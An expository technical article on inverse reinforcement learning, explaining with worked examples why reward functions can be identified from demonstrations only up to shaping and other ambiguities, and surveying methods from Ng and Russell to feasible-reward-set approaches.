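# Identifying reward functions from demonstrations, and what framing and context add

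## How goals are inferred from behaviour, and what it means to identify one

A woman walks home from her office through the park, although the route by road is just as short. She may like the trees, hope to meet a friend who often stands at the far gate, or want to avoid the traffic. The walk fits each of these goals, so an onlooker who sees her take it again the next evening still can't tell which one is hers.

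Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring goals from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives each state of the world (or each state and action) a number for how much the agent wants it. An algorithm then searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. In IRL, an observer, who may be a person or a program, watches a demonstrator and tries to infer the reward function behind the actions. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) suggests that a machine could use IRL to learn a skill by watching an expert, and that a scientist could use it to find out which reward a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising.

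Knowing the reward helps an observer predict what the woman will do when her circumstances change. Imitation learning roughly amounts to recording what she does in each place and copying it, which works well until something changes. If the council closes the park, the record doesn't show what she will do next, but an observer who knew what she was after could make a decent guess. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give this as their reason for studying the problem. They borrow it from the economist Robert Lucas, who argued that people's decision rules change when government policy changes, so a model of their old decisions is misleading about their new ones.

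*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a good example, Denmark's car tax. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily and has hardly varied the rate, so there is little evidence of how Danes would behave under a low one. Economists therefore used car owners' behaviour under the high tax to infer what they want, and computed what the same people would do under other rates. Their model predicts that a lower tax on new cars, together with a higher one on fuel, would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. The largest real-world use of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved a global measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

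### States, actions and values

The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process. It has a set of *states* (here, the places where the woman can be) and a set of *actions* she can take in each. *Transition rules* give the probability of each next state based only on the present state and the action. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step she has to wait for it. These four things make up the environment. The reward function is separate, and in IRL it is unknown. A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which an agent picks an action in each state.

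Two more quantities connect rewards to choices. The *value* V(s) of a state is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the same total if she begins with action a:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected V of the next state)

From the office, the woman can enter the park, which leads to the far gate and then home, or the road, which leads to a street corner and then home. Suppose γ = 0.9 and arriving home is worth 10. She likes the park, so entering it is worth 1, and every other step is worth 0. The value of being in the park is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the action value of choosing the park is 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1. The value of being on the road is also 9, but entering it is worth 0, so the action value of choosing the road is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

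Now suppose that she is indifferent to the park but hopes to meet the friend at the gate, which is worth 1.11 to her. The value of being in the park rises to 10.11, so the action value of choosing it is again 0 + 0.9 × 10.11 = 9.1. The two reward functions differ but give the same action values at the office. This is a small example of potential shaping, a change of reward that does not change behaviour in the given environment.

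### The optimal and the noisy demonstrator

An observer can infer a reward from actions only by assuming something about how rewards lead to actions. This assumption is called the *planner model*, and most of the literature uses one of two versions.

An *optimal demonstrator* always takes an action with the highest action value. Her choices show which action is best, but not by how much. She would take the park every evening whether its action value exceeded the road's by 1 or by 0.001.

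A *noisy demonstrator* takes better actions more often but takes every action sometimes. Formally she maximises reward plus a bonus, weighted by a number λ, for the entropy of her policy, which measures how evenly she spreads her choices. Her action values include the expected future bonus, and the probability of an action is

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/λ), where the sum runs over all actions b.

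With λ = 1 the woman takes the park on 73 per cent of evenings, and with λ = 0.5 on 88 per cent. As λ approaches 0 she becomes an optimal demonstrator. Her inconsistency helps the observer, who can infer how much better the park is from how often she takes it, though not why it is better. When λ = 1, the logarithm of 73/27 is about 1, which is the gap between 9.1 and 8.1.

The Boltzmann-rational demonstrator is a close relative of this model, but its action values come from a perfectly optimal future with no entropy bonus. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses the two separately. Real people may fit neither model, because they can plan badly or plan with a construal, a simplified version of the environment that leaves parts of it out.

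### Three meanings of "identify"

The *consistent set* is the set of all reward functions that explain the observed behaviour under a given planner model. The most ambitious aim is to shrink it to the one true reward function. This is impossible from behaviour alone, even for the helpful noisy demonstrator, because adding the same number to every reward leaves her policy unchanged, as Cao and colleagues point out.

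A more modest aim is to identify the reward *up to a constant*, so that the rewards left in the consistent set differ only by one number added everywhere. Sometimes the scale is undetermined too. Doubling every reward does not change how an optimal demonstrator behaves. It does change how a noisy one behaves, raising the figure in the example from 73 to 88 per cent, but an observer who does not know λ could attribute the higher figure to less noise. For most purposes neither the constant nor the scale matters.

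The third aim, *transfer*, is to recover enough to predict or choose behaviour in another environment. Suppose the council moves the park's exit, so that the path comes out at the street corner and misses the gate.

| | She likes the park | She hopes for the friend |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for entering the park | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for reaching the far gate | 0 | 1.11 |
| Reward for arriving home | 10 | 10 |
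| Action value of the park, old exit | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Action value of the road | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Chance that she takes the park, old exit (λ = 1) | 73% | 73% |
| Action value of the park, new exit | 9.1 | 8.1 |
| Chance that she takes the park, new exit (λ = 1) | 73% | 50% |

An observer who only wants to predict her behaviour under the old layout can use either column, but the choice matters under the new one. Skalse and colleagues turn this into a general test. They treat the data as a function f of the true reward, and the quantity to be computed as another function g. The data suffice if any two rewards with the same f also have the same g. They call the amount of ambiguity that a use can accept its *ambiguity tolerance*. This tolerance depends on both the data and the purpose, so a reward function can be identified well enough only for a particular use.

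A reward function can fit behaviour perfectly without capturing the demonstrator's goal, as a construction in Rawat and Rust shows. It sets the reward of each action equal to the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes it. For the woman, this gives −0.31 for the park, −1.31 for the road and 0 for every later step, where she has no choice to make. This reward reproduces the 73 per cent exactly but includes nothing for getting home. If a bench with no reward of its own were added to the park, an observer relying on this reward function would have no reason to expect her ever to leave the bench.

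Rawat and Rust cite results showing that some predictions about changed environments hold for every reward consistent with the observed behaviour, so one can make them safely without choosing among those rewards. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a reward learned from a noisy demonstrator in one environment carries over only to environments that leave sufficiently similar parts of the reward undetermined.

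### What more data can and cannot do

This ambiguity is different from ordinary sampling error, which shrinks with more observations. An observer who has watched 100 evenings will estimate the 73 per cent with a standard error of about four percentage points, and after 10,000 evenings the error is about 0.4. Cao and colleagues separate the two problems. The statistical problem is to estimate the demonstrator's policy and the transition rules, and counting recovers both if she visits every state repeatedly. The inverse problem is to determine which rewards could have produced the policy once it is known exactly.

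Observing more evenings does not help with the second half, because the park-lover and the friend-seeker generate data with the same distribution. Kang (2026) states the general result in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that no estimator can tell two such rewards apart using such data alone. The problem also extends beyond passive observation. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) finds that ambiguity remains even when a teacher gives unlimited, idealised feedback, if the single environment used for teaching does not exercise every direction in which rewards can vary.

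### The likelihood rule

Bayes' rule makes the point exact. For two candidate rewards r₁ and r₂,

P(r₁ | data) / P(r₂ | data) = [P(r₁) / P(r₂)] × [P(data | r₁) / P(data | r₂)]

The left side is the odds after seeing the data, and the first factor on the right is the odds before seeing it. If the two rewards predict the data equally well, the last factor is 1 and the odds don't change, so any preference the observer ends up with between them comes from the prior.

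The same rule applies to any extra signal, such as a glance, a remark or a hint about what the demonstration is for. A signal multiplies the odds by P(signal | r₁, data) / P(signal | r₂, data), so it helps only if it is more likely under one reward than the other. Suppose the woman sometimes telephones someone before she leaves. If the observer believes she would call on 80 per cent of evenings if she hopes to see the friend, but on 20 per cent if she just likes the park, one call multiplies the odds that she hopes to see the friend by four. If the observer believes the calls are about work, and so equally likely in either case, the factor is 1.

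The 80 and the 20 are hard to establish because the walks don't supply them. They are a model of how the signal arises, and if that model is wrong, the odds still move and the observer becomes more confident in the wrong reward.

### Feedback as a choice from a set of options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a general recipe for building such models. They treat almost anything a person does towards a robot as an approximately rational choice from a set of options. The observer has to specify two ingredients. One is the set itself, which is often implicit. The other is a *grounding*, which maps each option to a robot trajectory, or to a spread of trajectories, because a sentence or a shove has no reward of its own and a trajectory does. The probability of an option c is then proportional to

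exp(β × expected reward of the trajectories that c stands for)

where a larger β means a more rational person. It has the same form as the noisy demonstrator's rule, with whole trajectories in place of single actions.

In a demonstration, the options are all the trajectories the person could have shown, and each stands for itself. In a correction, the person pushes a moving robot arm. The options are all the pushes available at that moment, and the grounding maps each push to the planned trajectory, bent smoothly to pass through the new point. With language, the options are the instructions the person might have given, and each stands for all the trajectories consistent with it, with equal probability. Read literally, "Do not go into the water" is fully obeyed by a robot that stands still, but the model also accounts for the plainer instruction the person could have given if they had wanted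 it to stand still.

What the observer learns depends on what the person could have done instead. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to reach a goal near a rug on a grid. The reward has three weights, for avoiding the rug, keeping it clean and reaching the goal. They assume a perfectly rational person, so each choice gives a list of inequalities in which the chosen option earns at least as much reward as every alternative. A demonstration that goes round the rug rules out rewards that favour walking on it or dirtying it. It also rules out rewards that penalise reaching the goal, because some of the alternatives never got there. A correction gives similar information about the rug but none about the goal, because every alternative push would also have ended at the goal. They warn that an implicit option set is risky because the observer never sees it and may assume the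 wrong one.

Several signals are combined by multiplying their probabilities, which assumes that the signals are independent given the reward. This assumption seems doubtful for a glance and a step that come from the same plan.

The recipe's formula also limits what it can distinguish. Under the old layout, both of the woman's possible rewards give each complete route from the office the same total, 9.1 through the park and 8.1 by the road. Any push or sentence that grounds to those routes is therefore equally probable under both rewards and does not change their odds. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that anything one can compute from an ambiguous quantity is at least as ambiguous. An option can separate the two rewards only if it stands for something on which they differ, such as a route through the park that misses the gate. The telephone call avoided this limit only because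 the observer's model tied it directly to the friend.

### Origins

Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed the problem of inferring goals from behaviour for control engineering, asking for all the performance indices for which a given control law is optimal. He gave a complete analysis for linear systems with quadratic costs and a single control variable. According to Cao and colleagues, economists took up related questions in the 1970s, including Thomas Sargent, who worked from observed demand for labour. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, brought the problem into machine learning, and Cao and colleagues credit him with immediately noticing that it is ill-posed. Two years later, Ng and Russell characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal.

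Econometricians had meanwhile built almost the same theory under the name *dynamic discrete choice*. John Rust's 1987 model, whose standard example is the decision to replace a bus engine, explains inconsistent behaviour differently from the noisy-demonstrator model. In Rust's model, the person always chooses optimally, but small shocks to her preferences, which she feels and the observer cannot see, change which option is best. Kang proves that for shocks of the usual form, suitably scaled, the two models yield the same action values, policy and distribution of data, so an observer cannot distinguish them from any record of states and actions.

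The two fields resolve ambiguity differently. Econometricians commonly assume a value for the reward of one action in each state, which determines the rest. Kang calls this a normalisation rather than a restriction, and he is right as far as fitting the observed behaviour is concerned. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous" because a wrong value does not worsen the fit but can distort predictions for a changed environment, which econometricians need the reward to make.

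## An optimal demonstrator watched in one environment

Suppose a demonstrator never makes a mistake, and an observer knows the environment exactly and knows what the demonstrator would do in every state, including those she never visits. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* starts from this case, which should be the easiest to learn from. It describes every reward function that makes her policy optimal, and shows that there are always infinitely many.

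### The condition for optimality

Let the reward depend only on the state, so that she receives R(s) for each step she spends in s. The value of s is that reward plus the discounted value of wherever she goes next. Writing this down for every state at once gives the Bellman equations for her policy π:

V = R + γP_πV

V and R are columns with one number per state. P_π is a table with one row per state, and the row for s gives the probability of each next state if she follows π. Solving for V gives

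V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists whenever γ is below 1. It equals I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, which adds up her future visits to each state and counts later ones for less.

Now suppose she takes some action a once and then returns to her policy. If P_a is the table of probabilities for that action, P_aV gives the expected value of the state she lands in. She receives R(s) in the current state whatever she does, so only the next state matters. Her policy is optimal exactly when no single departure of this kind helps, because if none helps from any state, no series of them does either. So P_πV must be at least P_aV in every state, and substituting the formula for V gives Ng and Russell's theorem. The policy π is optimal for R exactly when

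(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, go through the same steps.

The observer knows everything to the left of R, so each row is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. If two reward functions satisfy a linear inequality, any weighted average of them does too, so the set of consistent reward functions is convex. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) points out that with an upper and a lower limit on each reward, this set is a polytope, a solid with flat faces.

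The zero reward always belongs to this set, because putting R = 0 into the theorem gives 0 ≥ 0. So does every other constant reward, because someone who is indifferent to everything does equally well whatever she does. Amin and Singh conclude that no algorithm can be guaranteed to recognise such a person, since she may act just like someone with real goals. They therefore require an algorithm to succeed only when the true reward is not constant.

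### Three rooms in a row

Three rooms stand in a row, with L on the left, M in the middle and G, the goal, on the right. Each step spent in L gives a reward of 0, each step in M gives r and each step in G gives 1. The discount factor is 0.9. The demonstrator can go left, go right or stay, and moving into an end wall counts as staying. She walks to G from wherever she starts and then stays there.

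Under this policy, V(G) = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. From M she gets r and then moves to G, so V(M) = r + 0.9 × 10 = 9 + r. From L she gets 0 and then moves to M, so V(L) = 0.9 × (9 + r) = 8.1 + 0.9r. The theorem compares the room she moves to with the rooms she could have moved to.

| She is in | She moves to | She could have moved to | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | M | L | 9 + r ≥ 8.1 + 0.9r | r ≥ −9 |
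| M | G | M | 10 ≥ 9 + r | r ≤ 1 |
| M | G | L | 10 ≥ 8.1 + 0.9r | r ≤ 2.11 |
| G | G | M | 10 ≥ 9 + r | r ≤ 1 |

Every r from −9 to 1 passes all four tests. At −9, the penalty for one step in M exactly cancels what the goal is worth to her from there, so staying in L forever would be just as good for her. At 1, she likes M as much as G. Her walk is the same for every r in this range, so we can't tell from it whether she hates the middle room or likes it almost as much as the goal.

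Fixing L at 0 and G at 1 removes only the harmless choice of scale and additive constant. In these three rooms, every non-constant reward consistent with the demonstrations can be shifted and rescaled into this form, so the range from −9 to 1 covers all the ambiguity that matters.

### Picking one reward from the set

A program that has to output one reward function needs a rule for selecting it from the consistent set. Amin and Singh describe much of the earlier work on IRL as designing such rules.

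Ng and Russell choose the reward that most clearly separates the demonstrator's actions from the alternatives. In each state, they take the value of the room she moves to and subtract the value of the next-best option. They add up these margins and subtract a penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. This λ is unrelated to the noise level of a noisy demonstrator. They include the penalty because it leaves only a few states with nonzero rewards, and they consider a simpler explanation better. Each reward must also lie between −R_max and R_max, since otherwise scaling up the rewards could make the margins arbitrarily large.

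For the three rooms, the quantity to maximise within the consistent set works out as

2.9R(G) − 1.9R(M) − R(L) − λ(|R(L)| + |R(M)| + |R(G)|).

With R_max = 1, the answer depends on λ as follows.

| Penalty weight λ | Chosen rewards for L, M, G | r, with L rescaled to 0 and G to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | −1, −1, 1 | 0 |
| between 1 and 1.9 | 0, −1, 1 | −1 |
| between 1.9 and 2.9 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
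| above 2.9 | 0, 0, 0 | undefined |

As λ rises, the inferred reward makes M no worse than L, then clearly worse, then no worse again. Finally it is zero everywhere, although the demonstrator's behaviour has not changed. The switching comes from the penalty, which depends on each reward's distance from an arbitrary zero. Zhu and colleagues prove that there is always a weight above which the method returns the zero reward, and they suggest searching for a λ just below it, which here means r = 0.

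The method can still work well. Zhu and colleagues tested it on a 16-by-16 grid in which one move in ten went in a random direction. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, where a random reward would score about 0, and its optimal policy matched the demonstrator's in 94 per cent of states. (The other 6 per cent are presumably ties, since the constraints only require her action to be no worse than the rest.) They could measure the similarity only because they had written the true reward themselves, whereas a real demonstrator's true reward is unknown.

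The answer depends on the margin. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out a version that requires the demonstrator's action to beat each alternative by at least 1 and penalizes any shortfall, so the zero reward now incurs a penalty. If the penalty is high enough to prevent shortfalls and the observer chooses the reward with the smallest sum of squares, M comes out at 0.09, slightly better than L.

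#### Maximum entropy

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) describes each state by *features*, measurable properties such as which room it is, and treats the reward as a weighted sum of them. Many probability distributions over paths have the same average feature totals as the demonstrations. The method chooses the one with the highest entropy, which assumes as little as possible beyond those totals. Under that distribution, a path's probability is proportional to exp(total reward along the path), and the method finds the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) presents this as a way to avoid the bias that margin methods introduce.

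The assumption that the method keeps to a minimum is about paths, though, and the observer wants to know about M. Suppose the observer records two moves from L, first to M and then to G. Five paths of that length are possible. With L and G held at 0 and 1, and no discounting, the probability of the observed one is

exp(1 + r) / [1 + 2exp(r) + exp(2r) + exp(1 + r)],

which is highest at r = 0, where it is 40 per cent. If the recording runs for one more step, in which she merely stays in G, the best fit moves to about r = −1.1. The longer recording adds many possible paths that linger in M, and the fit improves if M is unpleasant enough to make them unlikely. Yet an observer who already knew her policy has learned nothing from the extra step.

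Letting the scale vary as well makes the problem worse, because the fit keeps improving as the rewards grow. The formula describes someone who sometimes takes worse paths, and this demonstrator never does. In the two-move recording, for every r between −1 and 1, the probability of her path approaches 1 as the scale grows, so the method has no finite answer.

#### A prior

Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir proposed in 2007, applies Bayes' rule to a prior over reward functions. Their method assumes some noise in the demonstrator's choices, but the logic is easiest to see without any. An optimal demonstrator always makes the observed walk if r is between −9 and 1, and never makes it otherwise. The update therefore rules out every value outside that range and leaves the relative probabilities of the values inside it unchanged.

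An observer who starts with r equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 10 ends with an average r of −4 and 90 per cent confidence that she dislikes M. Another, who starts with a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, ends with an average of −0.29 and 59 per cent confidence. Both have reasoned correctly from the same walk. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) also choose an average, the centroid of the consistent set under a chosen prior, and derive a formula for it.

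Bayesian IRL's one advantage over the other rules is that it reports a spread. The first observer can see that r might be anywhere from −9 to 1 and can avoid relying on the average, −4. That advantage disappears if a later step in the program uses only the average.

### When matching behaviour is enough

Perhaps none of this matters if the aim is to get a machine to do the task. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the classic defence. They assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights w. Let μ(π) be the *feature expectations* of a policy, meaning the discounted total of each feature that it can expect to collect. The value of the policy is then

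value of π = w · μ(π).

If a learner's policy has the same feature expectations as the expert's, it has the same value for any w. A near match gives nearly the same value, provided the weights are not too large.

In the three-room example, the features can be the rooms themselves. Starting from L, the demonstrator's discounted visits are 1 to L, 0.9 to M and 8.1 to G, so her total discounted reward is 0.9r + 8.1. A learner with the same discounted visits earns the same reward whatever the value of r, so it can match her without estimating r.

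The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights, computes the best policy for them, compares that policy's feature expectations with the expert's and adjusts the weights. It repeats these steps until the two sets of expectations are close. Abbeel and Ng prove that it stops after a small number of rounds with performance close to the expert's, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. According to Arora and Doshi, the number of demonstrations it needs depends on the number of features and not on the size of the state space. In the best-known success of IRL in this style, engineers inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features and used them to train a remote-controlled helicopter to fly advanced manoeuvres.

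The argument is sound for a machine that will do the same job in the same place, which covers a lot of useful work. It fails if any of its conditions is not met.

The feature list may be incomplete. Suppose the demonstrator dislikes crossing room M only when its light is off, and the features record which room she is in but not whether the light is on. A learner can match exactly how often she visits each room and still cross M in the dark every time.

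The environment may also change. If a builder adds a corridor from L to G that bypasses M, we can't tell from her old visit totals whether she would go out of her way to use it. We could work this out from her actual reward, but a selection rule may have picked a different one.

Sometimes the goal is to learn the reward itself, as when a psychologist wants to know what motivates a mouse. The usual test of success is misleading in these cases because it judges a learned reward by the behaviour it produces. Arora and Doshi recommend comparing the value of the learned policy with the value of the expert's, both under the true reward. If the true r is 0.9 and the algorithm infers −8.9, the two policies are identical, so the measured error is zero even though the inferred reward is wrong.

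### Demonstrators who are not optimal

Ng and Russell's condition does not allow for mistakes. Suppose a demonstrator paces back and forth between L and M but would stay in G if she ever found herself there. For her to be optimal, M must be at least as valuable as L, L at least as valuable as both M and G, and G at least as valuable as M. All three values must then be equal, which requires a constant reward. One bad habit in the middle room therefore leads the method to infer that she has no preferences. Zhu and colleagues report the same problem with demonstrators who switch between conflicting subgoals, and avoid it by fitting a separate reward to each stretch of behaviour.

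Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, relax the condition and keep the whole consistent set, which they call the *feasible reward set*. They assume several demonstrators, none of whom need be optimal, and a declared limit ε_k on how far demonstrator k falls short of the best possible policy. Let d_k be her *occupancy measure*, the share of discounted time she spends on each pair of state and action. A reward r stays in the set if, for every k,

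(best achievable r · d) − r · d_k ≤ ε_k.

All rewards are non-negative and sum to 1, which fixes their scale. A linear program can check the condition without finding the best policy for every candidate reward. It requires a column v with v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ × (expected v of the next state) for every state and action. It also requires the demonstrator to come within ε_k of (1 − γ) times the average of v over the starting states. Any v that meets the first requirement is at least as high as the true optimal values, so she then also comes within ε_k of the best policy. Both requirements are linear in r and v, so the set is again a polytope.

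Even mistakes can be informative under this scheme. Suppose a demonstrator in L wastes one step before she walks to G. With rewards of 0 at L and 1 at G, the delay reduces her return by a tenth of V(L), or 0.81 + 0.09r. If the observer knows that she lost at most 0.5, then r can be no higher than about −3.4, because the loss is that small only if the walk through M is unpleasant. The optimal demonstrator's walk put r between −9 and 1, and the mistake narrows that range to between −9 and −3.4. But the new information came from knowing the 0.5 limit, and someone who can state her loss in units of reward must already know a good deal about what she wants.

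Kim and colleagues prove that adding another demonstrator never enlarges the set, and shrinks it exactly when some reward still in the set would put her further from optimal than her declared limit allows. They also bound how far the truly optimal policy can fall short under any reward left in the set. One bound is small if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally. The other needs no near-optimal demonstrator, as long as each badly wrong reward is excluded by at least one demonstrator's limit. These results assume that the declared limits are true. Even complete success only recovers the set that an optimal demonstrator would have given, which in the three rooms still runs from −9 to 1.

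They too need a selection rule, because the constant reward, under which nobody falls short, is still in the set. They suggest extra constraints, such as making actions that no demonstrator took strictly worse, or adding known differences in performance between demonstrators. They then choose the reward with the largest gap between the demonstrators' average return and that of a baseline policy assumed to be much worse, such as acting at random. In the three rooms, with rewards attached to rooms, a random baseline and a start in L, this rule puts all the reward on G and so sets r = 0. That choice is sensible, but her walk gives no evidence for r = 0 over r = −5.

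The first experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that each carried the agent from one square to another. In one test, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last. In the other, each knew a single, different portal. The score was how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the recovered reward, averaged over 20 random maps, so lower is better.

| | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
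|---|---|---|
| Increasing knowledge, feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasing knowledge, maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each, feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each, maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second test is more impressive because no demonstrator in it performed well alone. Maximum entropy IRL hardly improved, since it fits a reward to the pooled behaviour and so rewards the common mistakes. However, a low score shows only that the reward is compatible with the best behaviour, not that it singles that behaviour out. A constant reward would get a perfect 0 because it makes every policy optimal.

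The second experiment avoids this weakness. Kim and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on arithmetic problems that required up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators could use one tool and made dummy calls for the rest. Kim and colleagues then measured how often the learned model scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one. A constant reward would give 50 per cent. The feasible-set method's accuracy rose from 64 per cent with one demonstrator to 75 per cent with five, while maximum entropy averaged 32 per cent.

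In practice the limits ε_k may be unknown. Kim and colleagues then tune them, starting with loose values and tightening them while monitoring performance on held-out data and the size of constraint violations. They leave better ways of setting the limits to future work.

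## A noisy demonstrator whose action probabilities are known

In the three rooms, a wasted step narrowed the range of possible rewards only because someone had stated how much reward the demonstrator lost by taking it. Nobody has to state this for a noisy demonstrator, because her mistakes follow a known rule. An observer can work out how much reward she loses by each mistake from how often she makes it.

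Dividing one action's probability under that rule by another's and taking logarithms gives

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = λ log[π(a | s) / π(b | s)].

If λ = 1 and she takes one action twice as often as another, the first is better by log 2, or 0.69. If she takes it a thousand times as often, it is better by 6.9.

Large gaps are hard to measure in practice. If b is worse than a by 9, she takes b about once for every 8,100 times she takes a, so an observer would need tens of thousands of visits to that state to estimate the gap well. The observer must also know λ and be right about the form of her noise.

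Even if the observer knows all of this exactly, the gaps are still only differences between action values. An action value combines the reward for the action with the value of the state it leads to.

### One free number per state

Cao and colleagues worked out exactly how much this leaves open. For a noisy demonstrator, the value of a state is a smoothed maximum of its action values:

V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ), where the sum runs over all actions a.

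With this definition, her policy satisfies λ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Writing Q(s, a) as reward plus discounted future value, and moving the reward to one side, gives

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) − γE[v(s′)] + v(s),

where v is her value function and E[v(s′)] is the expected v of the next state. Every reward that explains her behaviour must therefore have this form. Their Theorem 1 is the converse. Pick any function v at all, one number per state, and the formula gives a reward under which she would behave exactly as observed, with v as her value function.

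The proof has two steps. First, suppose that v gives the values of the next states. The action value of a is then r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)], which, by the formula, equals λ log π(a | s) + v(s). The smoothed maximum of these action values is v(s) + λ log Σ π(a | s). The probabilities sum to 1, so the log term is 0 and the smoothed maximum is v(s), which shows that v is consistent with itself.

The second step shows that the true value function V must equal v. If V exceeded v anywhere, the excess at the state where it is largest could only come from the next states, discounted by γ. None of those states has a larger excess, so the largest excess would be at most γ times itself, which is impossible for a positive number when γ is below 1. The same argument rules out V falling below v.

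Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, we have nk rewards to find. The k probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n of the unknowns free. One of these is the harmless constant, because adding c to every v(s) adds (1 − γ)c to every reward. The other n − 1 correspond to real differences in what she wants.

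### Two rooms

Take two rooms, A and B, with two actions, stay and switch. Let λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, and suppose the demonstrator picks each action half the time in both rooms. Two choices of v give the following rewards.

| Action | Reward if v(A) = 0 and v(B) = 0 | Reward if v(A) = 0 and v(B) = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Switch from A to B | −0.69 | −9.69 |
| Stay in B | −0.69 | 0.31 |
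| Switch from B to A | −0.69 | 9.31 |

Under the first reward she is indifferent to everything, so she picks at random. Under the second she strongly dislikes entering B, somewhat likes staying there and strongly likes leaving. But the two actions still have equal values in each room, so she again picks each half the time. In A, the values are −0.69 + 0.9 × 0 = −0.69 for staying and −9.69 + 0.9 × 10 = −0.69 for switching. In B, they are 0.31 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.31 for staying and 9.31 + 0.9 × 0 = 9.31 for switching. The smoothed maximum is 0 in A and 10 in B, which matches the room values used in these calculations.

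The payments work like a deposit. She pays 9 at the door of B and gets 10 back one step later, which is worth 9 to her when she pays because she discounts by 0.9. If she stays in B, she gets her 10 back and pays another 9, so she is 1 better off for that step. She can't gain or lose from these payments by choosing a different route through the rooms, so they never affect what she does. Any other number would work in place of 10, including a negative one.

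Cao and colleagues found the same problem in a larger example. They generated random rewards and transition rules for 10 states and 5 actions, computed the noisy agent's policy, and gave it to a program that searched for a matching reward. From six random starting points, the program found rewards whose policies matched the true one almost perfectly, but the rewards themselves were wrong, even though the program had the exact policy and transition rules.

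### Potential shaping and the economists' version

The deposit is an example of potential shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward, for any function Φ of the state, never changes which policies are optimal. In Theorem 1, v corresponds to −Φ.

When a noisy demonstrator's λ is known and rewards depend only on the state and the action, two rewards give the same policy exactly when they differ by a shaping. Kang credits this result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for dynamic discrete choice. This result does not hold for an optimal demonstrator. In the three rooms, changing the reward for M from 0 to −5 leaves the optimal walk the same, even though the change is not a shaping.

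The economists' result also applies to the noisy demonstrator because their model of hidden shocks is equivalent to it. Kang proves this by giving the shocks a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, with mean zero and unit scale. Action a then has the highest sum of action value and shock with probability exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)), and the expected highest sum is log Σ exp(Q(s, b)). These are the noisy demonstrator's policy and value for λ = 1.

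Kang also shows why the economists' usual assumption, a known reward for one *anchor action* in each state, removes the free numbers. For λ = 1, the value function must then satisfy

V(s) = (assumed reward) − log π(anchor | s) + γE[V(next state after the anchor)].

These n equations in n unknown values have exactly one solution, from which every other reward follows.

In the two-room example, staying can serve as the anchor. If the observer assumes that staying is worth 0 in both rooms, the inferred reward for switching is also 0. If the observer instead assumes that staying is worth 0 in A and 1 in B, the inferred reward is −9 for switching from A to B and 10 for switching back. These are the two reward functions in the table, each raised by 0.69. Changing one assumed value by 1 makes the person seem strongly averse to moving from A to B instead of indifferent, and her behaviour gives no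 reason to prefer either assumption.

### Rewards that depend on where she lands

Skalse and colleagues let the reward depend on the next state as well as the current state and action, which matters when chance affects where an action leads. The demonstrator's choices depend only on an action's expected reward. An action that gives a reward of 2 or 0 with equal probability is the same to her as one that always gives 1, so an observer can't tell from her choices how the reward varies across outcomes. Skalse and colleagues call a change to the reward that keeps every action's expected reward fixed an *S′-redistribution*. Such a change can also assign any reward to a transition that never happens.

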